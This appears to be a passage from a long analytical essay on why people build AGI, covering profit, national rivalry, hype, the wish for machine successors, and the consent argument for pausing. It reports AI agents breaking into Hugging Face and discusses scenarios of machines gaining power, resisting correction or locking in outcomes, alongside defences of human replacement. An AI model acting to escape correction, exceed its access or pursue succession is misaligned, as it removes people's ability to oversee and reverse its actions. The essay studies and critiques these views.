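Figures like these can overstate the money involved. The $1 billion of 2015 was a pledge, and only about an eighth of it arrived. Companies still announce investments that depend on later conditions, and private companies often report revenue as a "run rate", which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. That number is unaudited, and it overstates annual revenue if customers leave. But even if the true totals were half of what companies announce, profit would still be the only one of the four motives that could attract enough money for frontier training year after year without government funding.

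The people doing the work aren't necessarily in it for the money. One of OpenAI's founding researchers joined despite a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI's founding team got $275,000 each, plus a small stake in start-ups backed by Altman's firm, Y Combinator. On the day of the launch, Altman heard DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers and asked Musk if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He thought they all believed in the mission, but he wanted to show that OpenAI would look after them.

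### National power

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. American and Chinese strategies are less blunt. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 focuses largely on spreading AI through industry and public services. *Winning the Race*, the White House plan of July 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

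Aguirre writes that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible revolution in military affairs, comparable to nuclear weapons. Private beliefs are hard to check, but American chip policy is at least consistent with his claim. Since 2022 the government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which costs American companies revenue. That would be harder to justify if the government cared only about economic growth.

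The claim that whoever wins AI wins everything depends on three conditions. First, the leader has to get so far ahead that others can't catch up by copying, as they have with most technologies. Recursive self-improvement might make that possible, if a lead of a few months in AI research grew instead of shrinking. Second, the leader has to be able to turn better AI into power over other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons. Third, it has to keep control of the AI. Aguirre thinks it would fail to do this, because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, and the country that won the race would lose the power it had gained to the AI.

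Amodei relies on a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. He says democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This can be right even if the lead doesn't last. A government that used AI to watch and control its own citizens for ten years would do enormous harm even if it never ruled the world. He also supports safety talks with China. He applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, a sign that governments want to avoid accidents as well as win.

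Governments came to AGI late. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found military connections in nine of 72 projects. Most of these were grants for basic research at American universities. The main exceptions were Cyc, a company that had helped American defence agencies analyse terrorism, and Soar, whose commercial partner advertised military uses. China took part in nine projects, six of which also involved the United States. The survey concluded that no government seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage, although it would have missed secret programmes. Talk of a national race over AGI is therefore mostly newer than the companies, which already had their own reasons to build it.

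### "Someone worse will build it otherwise"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. These emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the Tech Emails archive has collected them.

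Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever I do.
2. It matters a great deal who leads.
3. I would lead more responsibly than whoever would lead without me.
4. By joining in, I improve the odds of a responsible leader by enough to make up for speeding everyone up.

People tend to leave out the fourth premise. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if she does, and that entering the race would give her a 30% chance of leading. Her entry then lowers the danger by 0.3 × (20 − 10), or 3 percentage points. But it also makes her competitors hurry, and if that adds more than 3 points, she has made things worse. In general, entering helps only if *s*(*p* − *q*) > *r*, where *s* is her chance of taking the lead, *p* and *q* are the chances of disaster under the rival and under her, and *r* is the danger that the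 extra speed adds. The numbers in this example are invented, but anyone who uses the argument needs some estimate of the real ones, and Altman's email doesn't offer one.

A founder who says humanity will build AGI anyway may be right, but she leaves out the date, which is what she is most likely to change. In 2015 Hinton was saying AGI would not arrive before 2070, and AGI in 2070 would leave much more time for safety research than AGI in 2030.

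The argument is so powerful because it works for everyone. Imagine five founders who each think they are more careful than the other four. At least four of them are wrong, but none has any special reason to think she is one of them. All five add to the hurry, though only one can end up in the lead. Each company that enters also makes the first premise more convincing to the next founder. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. People who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. According to Aguirre, all three companies set out specifically to develop AGI, as DeepMind had before them.

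The founders didn't all mean the same thing by "worse", either. A worse builder might be careless, or might use control of AGI to rule. Musk mostly feared the second kind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That spring Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, suggested a remedy when he wrote that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

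Having many builders guards against a dictator, but it also makes carelessness more likely, since each has less time to be careful before somebody else gets there. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the risk. Sutskever and Musk agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In a later email, Musk's colleagues told him they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They had set out with Musk to be the better alternative, but they also objected to a company structure that would have let him become a dictator himself.

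None of this shows that the argument is always wrong. Amodei claims that Anthropic does make its rivals more careful. When a job candidate says that she chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is relevant evidence about the fourth premise. A good test would be whether rivals adopt the expensive practices as readily as the cheap ones. How rivals act when each would prefer that all of them slowed down is a separate problem, and part of the question of whether a pause would hold.

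### What projects and researchers say they want

Founders' stories cover only a few projects. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched academic papers, conference proceedings and the web for every active AGI project in the world, and found 45 in 30 countries. For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects and worked out that at least 70 had been active in 2017.

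A project could state several goals, so the columns add up to more than the number of projects.

| Stated goal | The 45 projects found in 2017 | The 70 now known to have been active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| To advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| To benefit enhanced or artificial beings | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| To make money | 1 | 4 | 3 |
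| To benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| To benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The middle column shows that most of the difference between the first and last columns comes from searching in new places, so the difference is weak evidence that the field turned from curiosity to helping humanity in three years. The new sources include Crunchbase, which lists start-ups, which tend to say that they want to help people.

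For-profit corporations ran 45 of the 72 projects, yet only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, and three corporate projects explicitly rejected it as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the true number seeking profit may well be higher, because they counted only explicit statements. A firm that marketed AGI as a business product didn't count unless it also said it sought profit. The survey is a good guide to how projects wanted to present themselves on their websites in 2020. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 said they aimed to benefit humanity, and no project of any kind said it sought military advantage.

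The table also gives every project the same weight, whether it is DeepMind or a hobbyist with some code on GitHub, although the largest projects had more than a hundred times as many full-time staff as the smallest. And the survey dates from before ChatGPT, when AGI was still a minority interest in the field.

Research papers are a different kind of evidence, because researchers write them for one another. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went sentence by sentence through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality the paper presented as desirable.

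Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. 68% mentioned no social need or effect, and only 4% made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one. Two of the 100 papers mentioned possible harms, and one of those mentioned only that harms might exist.

The simplest explanation for why the websites focus on humanity and the papers on performance is that authors write what reviewers reward. A paper about a faster training method doesn't need a paragraph about cancer, even though its author may have entered the field because of cancer. But a profession that rewards performance will get more of it, whatever its members hope for. Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers define these technical values in ways that concentrate power among those who already have it, though this interpretation is harder to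 check than the counts. The growth in corporate involvement is clearer, with the share of papers tied to corporations through authors or funding nearly doubling to 79% over the ten years.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. One question was what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% wanted progress to be slower than it was then, though most of them kept working in the field. Another 27% wanted the same speed and 38% wanted it faster, so the researchers were too divided to support a claim that "the builders" all want the same pace. The survey took place well before agents began to do much of the work of building new models, and the same people might answer differently now.

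### Where the staff and the money go

People describe their own motives generously, so it helps to look at what they spend money on. In *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reports on a panel at the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said there that every frontier laboratory except Google has hardly anyone working on medicine, because they earn their money from programming tools. He said some have one person working on it or none.

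Hendrycks was in a good position to know, since the panel's moderator said he had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before. But a panel remark is weaker evidence than a staff list, and he was also arguing for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold. His case for the pause is stronger if the big general models do little for medicine.

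If he is right, that looks bad for companies that promise cures. Their best answer is Amodei's own reason for leaving biology, that AI would eventually do more for medicine. On that theory, a laboratory should improve the general model first, and its healthcare team would be small at this stage. Hospitals and drug companies can also use a general model even if the laboratory employs no doctors.

This answer fits almost any staffing. A company would put its people on coding whether it only wanted money, since customers pay for coding, wanted to speed up its own research, which is largely programming, or sincerely meant to cure cancer in 2030. We therefore can't infer its motive from headcounts. The share of computing power that a company gives to medical research would be more informative, because it can't sell the same chip hours to programmers. A rise in that share as the models improved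 would be better evidence still, since the general-AI-first theory implies such a rise.

Choices in which two motives conflict are more revealing. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. A recent example is its delay in pre-training its next flagship model, which a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to volunteer for. But the delay is short, and Amodei announced it eleven days after new shareholders had paid for their shares. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the timing may mean nothing. A delay long enough for a competitor to take customers would be much stronger evidence.

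OpenAI's history is a less encouraging example of what happens when people need funding to act on their motives. Its founders wanted to keep AGI out of the hands of a single company. They had to stay near the frontier to do that, which took more money than donors would give, so they went to investors. Each step made sense given the one before, and none required anyone to become greedy. This suggests that knowing whether founders are sincere doesn't help much in predicting what their companies will do.

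### Whether hype made the goal

Some critics think all of this takes AGI too seriously. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that uncertainty and venture capital sustain the pursuit of AGI. Ordinary hype lasts a few years, and then people see whether the technology worked. He uses "deep hype" to describe promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, which nobody can check now.

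Vagueness also helps because, whereas a firm that promises better insulin either delivers it or doesn't, and finds it hard to recover from a failure, a firm that promises AGI can change what it means by the term. Its investors have a reason to keep repeating the promise, because the value of their stake depends on other people believing it. The promise then brings in more money and political attention, which make it look more credible. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks it also helps private companies escape democratic oversight, because regulation seems petty beside the future of humanity.

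This view has some merit. On the same DealBook panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that today's models already count as AGI, while other companies are still raising billions to reach it. The goal is not very precise if some people think it has been reached and others think it is years away. The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in 2015 also served mainly to persuade people.

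But the strongest version of the claim, that AGI has not been shown to be feasible and that nobody can test its promises, is less convincing now than when it was made. OpenAI's estimate that its agents roughly doubled their success on real research tasks in seven months is open to dispute, but it is a claim about the present. Amodei's forecast about diseases can also be tested, because it will have been wrong if most major diseases are still incurable in 2036.

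Venture capital did not invent the goal either. Cyc began in 1984. Of the 45 projects that Baum found in 2017, 20 were at universities, and most of the academic projects had the stated aim of advancing knowledge. Hinton was drawn to the problem when he thought its solution was more than fifty years away, which is too long for an investor to wait. Investors seem to have found a goal that curious people already had, chosen the version that needed the most computers, and greatly expanded it. Exaggeration can raise money for something that works, as it did in the 1840s, when railway promoters ruined thousands of investors but Britain still got its railways.

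Belsunces Gonçalves and Aguirre disagree about almost all the facts. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI is largely a fiction, while Aguirre thinks it may be a few years away. Yet both object to a small number of private companies making the decisions about AGI, and Aguirre wants governments to take control of those decisions. A critic who thinks AGI is hype can therefore ask who gave these companies the right to decide without first winning the argument over whether it is hype.

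## The wish to create successors to humanity

A few of the people who build AI, or who want others to build it, hope that machines will one day replace humanity. They often call this succession, and most imagine a gradual handover rather than a massacre. The other motives for building AI involve some benefit to people, such as knowledge, cures, money or safety from a rival, but someone could want succession even if people gained nothing from it.

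### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the best-known version in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit both genes and a culture, which they keep in brains, libraries and computers. That culture still depends on human beings, though machines do more of the work of maintaining it each year. Moravec expected machines to learn to repair, copy and improve themselves, after which they could pass culture from one generation of machines to the next without us, and our DNA would be "out of a job". He welcomed this, partly because he thought death was wasteful, since much of what people learn dies with them.

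In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called the machines our children because he predicted that they would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". The prediction about values matters most, because a machine that shared none of our values would be our child only in the sense that we had made it.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagined that by about 2050 robot companies would do nearly all the work, and governments would tax them to pay everyone a pension. Only humans would ever have the vote. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would get a severance payment, but would have to give up their legal rights as a human and leave Earth. Superintelligences would redesign themselves freely in space.

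Hugo de Garis, who ran a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, expected a less peaceful handover. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he asked who or what should be the dominant species on Earth and called for a world conference on the question. In *The Artilect War*, he later predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists would want to build them, Terrans would want to prevent this, and Cyborgs would want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains.

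Hugo de Garis's Cosmists think human concerns look petty in a universe billions of years old, and building godlike machines, which he calls artilects, gives them something like a religion. His Terrans fear that artilects might treat people as pests, and they object that the Cosmists are risking everyone else's lives as well as their own. De Garis expected a war between the two groups that would kill billions. He got that figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is a poor method of prediction, but the Terrans' objection doesn't depend on the forecast.

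### The quarrel between Page and Musk

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was "pro-human", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk testified in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that Page thought it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as the AI survived.

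Musk was a party to the lawsuit, and this version helped his case. The physicist Max Tegmark also described the argument in a book. He wrote that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought holding it back would be wrong. So two people remember Page favouring succession, but only Musk reports that he was indifferent to human extinction.

The insult can hardly be the whole reason OpenAI exists, either. Altman wrote to Musk in May about getting someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk didn't turn 44 until the end of June.

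### Whether succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is probably the most eminent researcher who defends succession openly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably take over:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
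2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton added that the result could be good or bad. Whether succession is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions, though people often conflate them. De Garis thought the artilects would be very hard to stop, and he feared for his grandchildren. Someone else could think succession would be wonderful but that humanity will probably prevent it.

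The claim that intelligence brings power is the easiest to doubt. The cleverest people don't reliably end up in charge, although humans did gain power over less intelligent animals. Moravec imagined robots far cleverer than the voters who tax them, but designed to accept the taxes. He also expected the robots to understand their customers well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". In that case the machines would have most of the power, as Sutton claims, even if people kept the vote.

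Even if Sutton is right on all four points, that is no reason to hurry. If succession will happen whatever we do, it will happen even if we delay. And as Belsunces Gonçalves points out, people who present a technology as unavoidable help attract money for it, so they may partly bring about what they predict.

Sutton also wants people to be proud of succession. He describes the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and now to designed things. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make. This is a poor description of today's language models, which companies train without understanding much of what goes on inside them. Sutton thinks such models are only part of intelligence, so he may have better-understood machines in mind, but the companies racing to build superintelligence may not wait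 for those.

### The argument that it would be good

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a much more careful case. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave them the planet's resources. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What matters about a future is how good the lives in it are, whatever species lives them.
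2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than people do.
3. Land, energy and materials are scarce, and artificial creatures could make better use of them.
4. So a future in which they had replaced us could be better than one in which we carried on.
5. When we can make future lives much better at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should.
6. So we should let them replace us.

Someone could agree that the machines' future would be better but deny that we have a duty to bring it about. Shiller defends the duty by comparing it with pollution. Suppose we keep polluting for our own gain, and people suffer for it two centuries from now. Our choice also affects which couples meet and have children, so those people would never have existed if we had stopped. We haven't made any of them worse off, but most of us still think we did wrong. Shiller concludes that we have reasons to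 care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. He finds it hard to see why we would have a duty to avoid making those lives worse but no duty to make them better.

A critic can reply that harming someone is worse than failing to help. Shiller answers that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if benefits could not make up for harms, we could hardly do anything.

The argument for replacing humans with machines depends on resources being scarce. Suppose the farmland and energy that keep one woman alive could keep ten machines, each exactly as happy as she is. Anyone who simply adds up happiness will prefer the machines. But if there is room for everybody, there is no need to choose. Moravec thought there was plenty of room, since superintelligence could grow in space for a very long time before it made "the barest mark on the galaxy". Shiller allows that we might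 keep a token number of humans for the sake of diversity, but if Moravec is right, the number wouldn't have to be small.

### Whether the successors would be conscious and live well

If humanity gave way to machines that felt nothing, no one would be left to enjoy the world or discover the mistake. Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) quotes Tegmark raising a similar worry about people who upload their minds into robots. If the robot is "a mere unconscious zombie", he says, the person has in effect committed suicide, though their friends may never realise it.

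Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and admits he can't properly defend this. He sketches an argument from animals. We believe they have experiences because similar processes in their heads make them behave somewhat as we do. That argument is weak for language models, which learned to sound human from human writing. Butlin, Long and colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems they examined. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether a machine was conscious, but he says the moral question would remain if we learned more. That seems right, though it means his argument gives nobody a reason to replace people now.

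Greater computing power wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't measure how wise or happy a being is. De Garis estimated that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second. He thought an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵² bits a second, which is 10³⁶ times as many.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty. We have these vices, he says, because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. But machines might face the same pressure. In the solar system Moravec imagines, free superintelligences compete, and one that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Moravec hoped that decency would survive there, since immortal beings with excellent memories would prefer to deal with trustworthy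 partners. That may work among equals, but a strong machine would have little reason to treat a weak one decently.

Companies would choose a machine's character for their own reasons. Their customers may want a contented servant, whose life would hardly be optimal in Shiller's sense. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior robots in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could make them enjoy it.

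It might be better to improve people instead, as de Garis's Cyborgs want to do. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that improved people would still need food and space. Some people think struggle and failure give life its depth. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial creatures obstacles too, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery.

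### People who exist and object

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children than the last, until the final humans live comfortably among their artificial descendants. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether carrying on would be wrong. Sutton also says change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

These limits make the view less frightening, but they are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. If everyone may go on having children, some people will, and humanity won't die out. It could die out voluntarily only if everyone agreed. It is hard to see who could volunteer on humanity's behalf, since Sutton's first reason for thinking succession inevitable was that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole. A company that built a successor without asking would be imposing it, which is what de Garis's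 Terrans complain about.

Shiller's duty also applies only when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Many people would see the end of the human line as an enormous loss, even if nobody died early. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that our lives can be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could live such lives. That is a reason to create them, but people could do so without dying out.

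Sutton compared AI to a child and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would be horrified by the idea. But children start out weak and grow up among adults who can restrain them, while a superintelligence might be stronger than everyone from the start. Patel used the comparison more modestly. He said parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives, but should teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone shares. Patel thought not, but he didn't think parents had to settle that before teaching their children these values.

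### Whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice

The charge of speciesism comes from arguments about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), used it to criticise people who discount an animal's pain because the animal isn't human. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race, and asks readers to set that attachment aside.

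The comparison works for suffering. If a machine could suffer, ignoring its pain because its brain was silicon would be prejudice. But someone can accept that and still refuse to let machines replace humanity. Suppose the people of a small country learned that their neighbours were happier and would use the land better, and a philosopher told them that the decent thing was to stop having children and let the neighbours have it. They would refuse, and few people would call them bigots. They could believe that their neighbours' happiness mattered as much as their own and still think they had no duty to give up their country.

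Shiller could reply that the gap between people and well-designed machines would be far wider than between any two nations. It's not obvious that a wider gap would make it more reasonable to ask people to accept replacement, since a mother can refuse to exchange her son for a happier boy without being mistaken about which boy is happier.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something close to Musk's position in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us, and thought people could reasonably side with humanity anyway. He also denied that anything matters from a cosmic point of view. Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", but if Williams is right, the universe has no point of view, and Sutton is describing what he himself values.

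Loyalty to humans isn't enough to decide which future to want, though. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that our descendants would be Nazis. Most people care a great deal about what their successors will value, whatever bodies those successors have.

### How many people want this

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome succession, so nobody knows how many would. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk that they might wipe us out, and the vote usually fell between 40/60 and 60/40. But people who attend a talk on this subject aren't typical of AI researchers, and voting to accept a risk of extinction doesn't imply wanting it. A few AGI projects in the 2020 survey aimed to benefit enhanced or artificial beings, but that doesn't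 imply a goal of replacing humans either.

The only other evidence of how common this view is comes from people's impressions. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price called the people who don't mind if AI pushes humanity aside "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his judgement that theirs is a "niche position" with some influential believers. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Price much the same. Lanier, a well-known critic of Silicon Valley, had little reason to play down the numbers. Landymore also notes that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

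### Why the motive matters for the pace

People who want a successor and people who want a tool need much of the same research. Moravec expected businesses to buy the first general-purpose robots for factories and warehouses, and households to buy them later for cleaning. Each generation would be more capable than the last, until in the 2030s an owner could tell a robot to "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". This could happen without any of the customers wanting a successor. De Garis likewise expected a huge robot industry and rival armies to keep the work going.

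The Alberta research institute Amii described Sutton's aim in 2022 as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the current goal of Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed as a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A law firm that wanted a cheap assistant to remember its clients would gladly use such a machine. The firm's payments could fund research towards succession even if every partner hated the idea. So changing Sutton's mind would probably do little to slow AI down, because customers would still pay for the technology.

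Customers and people who want AI to succeed humanity differ over control. Customers want a machine that they can switch off and that has no aims beyond theirs, so they have a reason to wait if a company can't yet control its next model. People who want succession may not regard losing control as a failure. In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) argued against centralised control "based on fear/safety". A ban on superintelligence would defeat his purpose but leave customers with most of their tools.

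Yet people who want succession also have a reason to go slowly. If what they value is conscious, flourishing minds, then a successor that felt nothing, or that lived in misery, would be a catastrophe by their own standards. They often point out that the universe is billions of years old, and on that scale they would lose very little by spending another fifty years finding out which machines can be happy.

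## The case for stopping until society has decided

A few companies could settle several questions for everyone, including whether machines should succeed humanity, just by building what they plan to build. Some people conclude that the companies should stop until everyone else has had a say. Even someone who expected superintelligence to be perfectly safe could object that nobody had asked her whether she wanted it.

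### What building settles

The best-known list of these questions comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that called for a six-month halt. Its signatories, who now number 31,810, asked whether we should let machines fill our media with propaganda and whether we should automate every job, even the fulfilling ones. They also asked whether we should develop minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. They said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

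A company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, so machine minds could multiply much faster than any human population ever has and come to outnumber human minds. If they also thought better than we do, most discoveries and plans would come from them, and people would increasingly have to live with results they couldn't check.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He won't get a vote on it, because a freight company only has to find that the trucks cost less than the drivers. Decisions can also pass to machines without a vote. If a bank's software judges loans more accurately than its staff do, the bank may well stop employing anyone with the authority to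 overrule it.

Aguirre also fears that a handful of giant companies will absorb much of social and economic life, and will then either take over governments or fall under their control. Whoever controls the AI systems has to choose their values, and solving alignment would only make this choice more important. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to move her elderly mother into a care home. Families in Lagos, Seoul and Stockholm might answer quite differently, but one company's training could nudge all of them the same way.

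Finally, building AI may leave people unable to reverse these choices later. A country that automates too many jobs can tax the machines or subsidise human workers, and try something else after the next election. But if people build minds that replace them, they may not get to reconsider. The case for stopping is therefore much stronger for the letter's question about replacing humans than for its question about automating jobs.

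### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend to make such choices without noticing. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. At that time, a government could have planned towns around trams for little extra money. Fifty years later, people knew about crashes and smog, but millions lived in suburbs they could hardly leave without a car.

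Collingridge described changes that become expensive but that people sometimes still pay for, as when governments took the lead out of petrol. Those who want to stop AI think people might be unable to change a superintelligence however much they spent, because the system or its owners could prevent it. This would be lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse. Lock-in already happens on a small scale, for example when a company publishes a model for anyone to download and can't get the copies back.

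There is much less evidence for the extreme kind of lock-in. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face fought back with its own AI, according to Constantin. The incident doesn't show that people can't stop such systems, but a superintelligence would be much harder to stop.

The dilemma is also a problem for people who want to stop and deliberate. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, citizens who debate it in advance may worry about the wrong problems. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct after they discover their mistakes. This supports building gradually and watching closely while correction remains possible, and stopping before it becomes impossible, though nobody knows when that will be.

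### The argument from consent

The argument for stopping goes roughly like this:

1. Building superintelligence would settle these questions for everyone, including people who never use it.
2. Some of the results would lock in.
3. Most of the people affected haven't agreed to this.
4. It is wrong to impose an irreversible change of this size on people who haven't agreed to it.
5. At the current pace, developers will finish before the public has had time to deliberate.
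6. So development should stop until people have decided.

People who make this argument often leave out the moral premise that imposing such a change is wrong. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Aguirre's complaint that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". A surgeon who is certain that an operation will help still has to ask the patient, even though the patient knows far less about surgery. Similarly, a developer who believes superintelligence will make people better off would still have to ask them.

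*The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, also argues that building superintelligence without a global consensus would be unfair, because it would expose everyone to the risks without giving everyone a share of the benefits. A farmer in Bangladesh would run the same risk of disaster as a shareholder in California, but might gain very little if things went well.

Consent to superintelligence differs from consent to surgery because a patient decides only about her own body, while superintelligence would affect everyone. Eight billion people will never all agree, and if one refusal could stop a technology, nobody would build anything. So "consent" has to mean something weaker, such as a majority vote or an agreement between governments, which would still impose superintelligence, or a ban on it, on some people. Nobody voted on the printing press either, and it helped to start religious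 wars. The best reply is that consent matters more when people can't reverse the result, so the argument relies heavily on the claim that the effects of superintelligence would be locked in.

Stopping also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as a man with an incurable disease who would have to wait for a treatment that AI might have found. Advocates of stopping can answer that governments can lift a pause but may be unable to undo superintelligence. A pause therefore leaves the decision open for humanity, though not for the man if he dies before it ends.

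Opponents reject different steps in the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves, who regards AGI as largely hype, would deny that companies are about to settle anything so large. Sutton would also deny it, because he thinks succession will come whatever any company chooses. OpenAI's proposal to raise the limits on superintelligence as confidence grows depends on lock-in being avoidable, because people would have to be able to notice a mistake and stop raising the limits.

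President Trump seems to reject the idea that everyone affected should have a say. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026 he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". But in the same speech he announced that official documents would call all AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" sounded fake, so he may not have meant machines that far exceed people.

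Amodei agrees that society needs time to deliberate but thinks slowing down can provide it. Max Hodak objects to stopping on practical grounds. He told the DealBook panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The most important of these disagreements seems to be whether people could correct their mistakes with AI or would be locked into them. If mistakes can be corrected, companies can build now and the public can decide later what to keep. Otherwise, even a small chance of getting it wrong is a good reason to ask the public first.

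### What each proposal would stop

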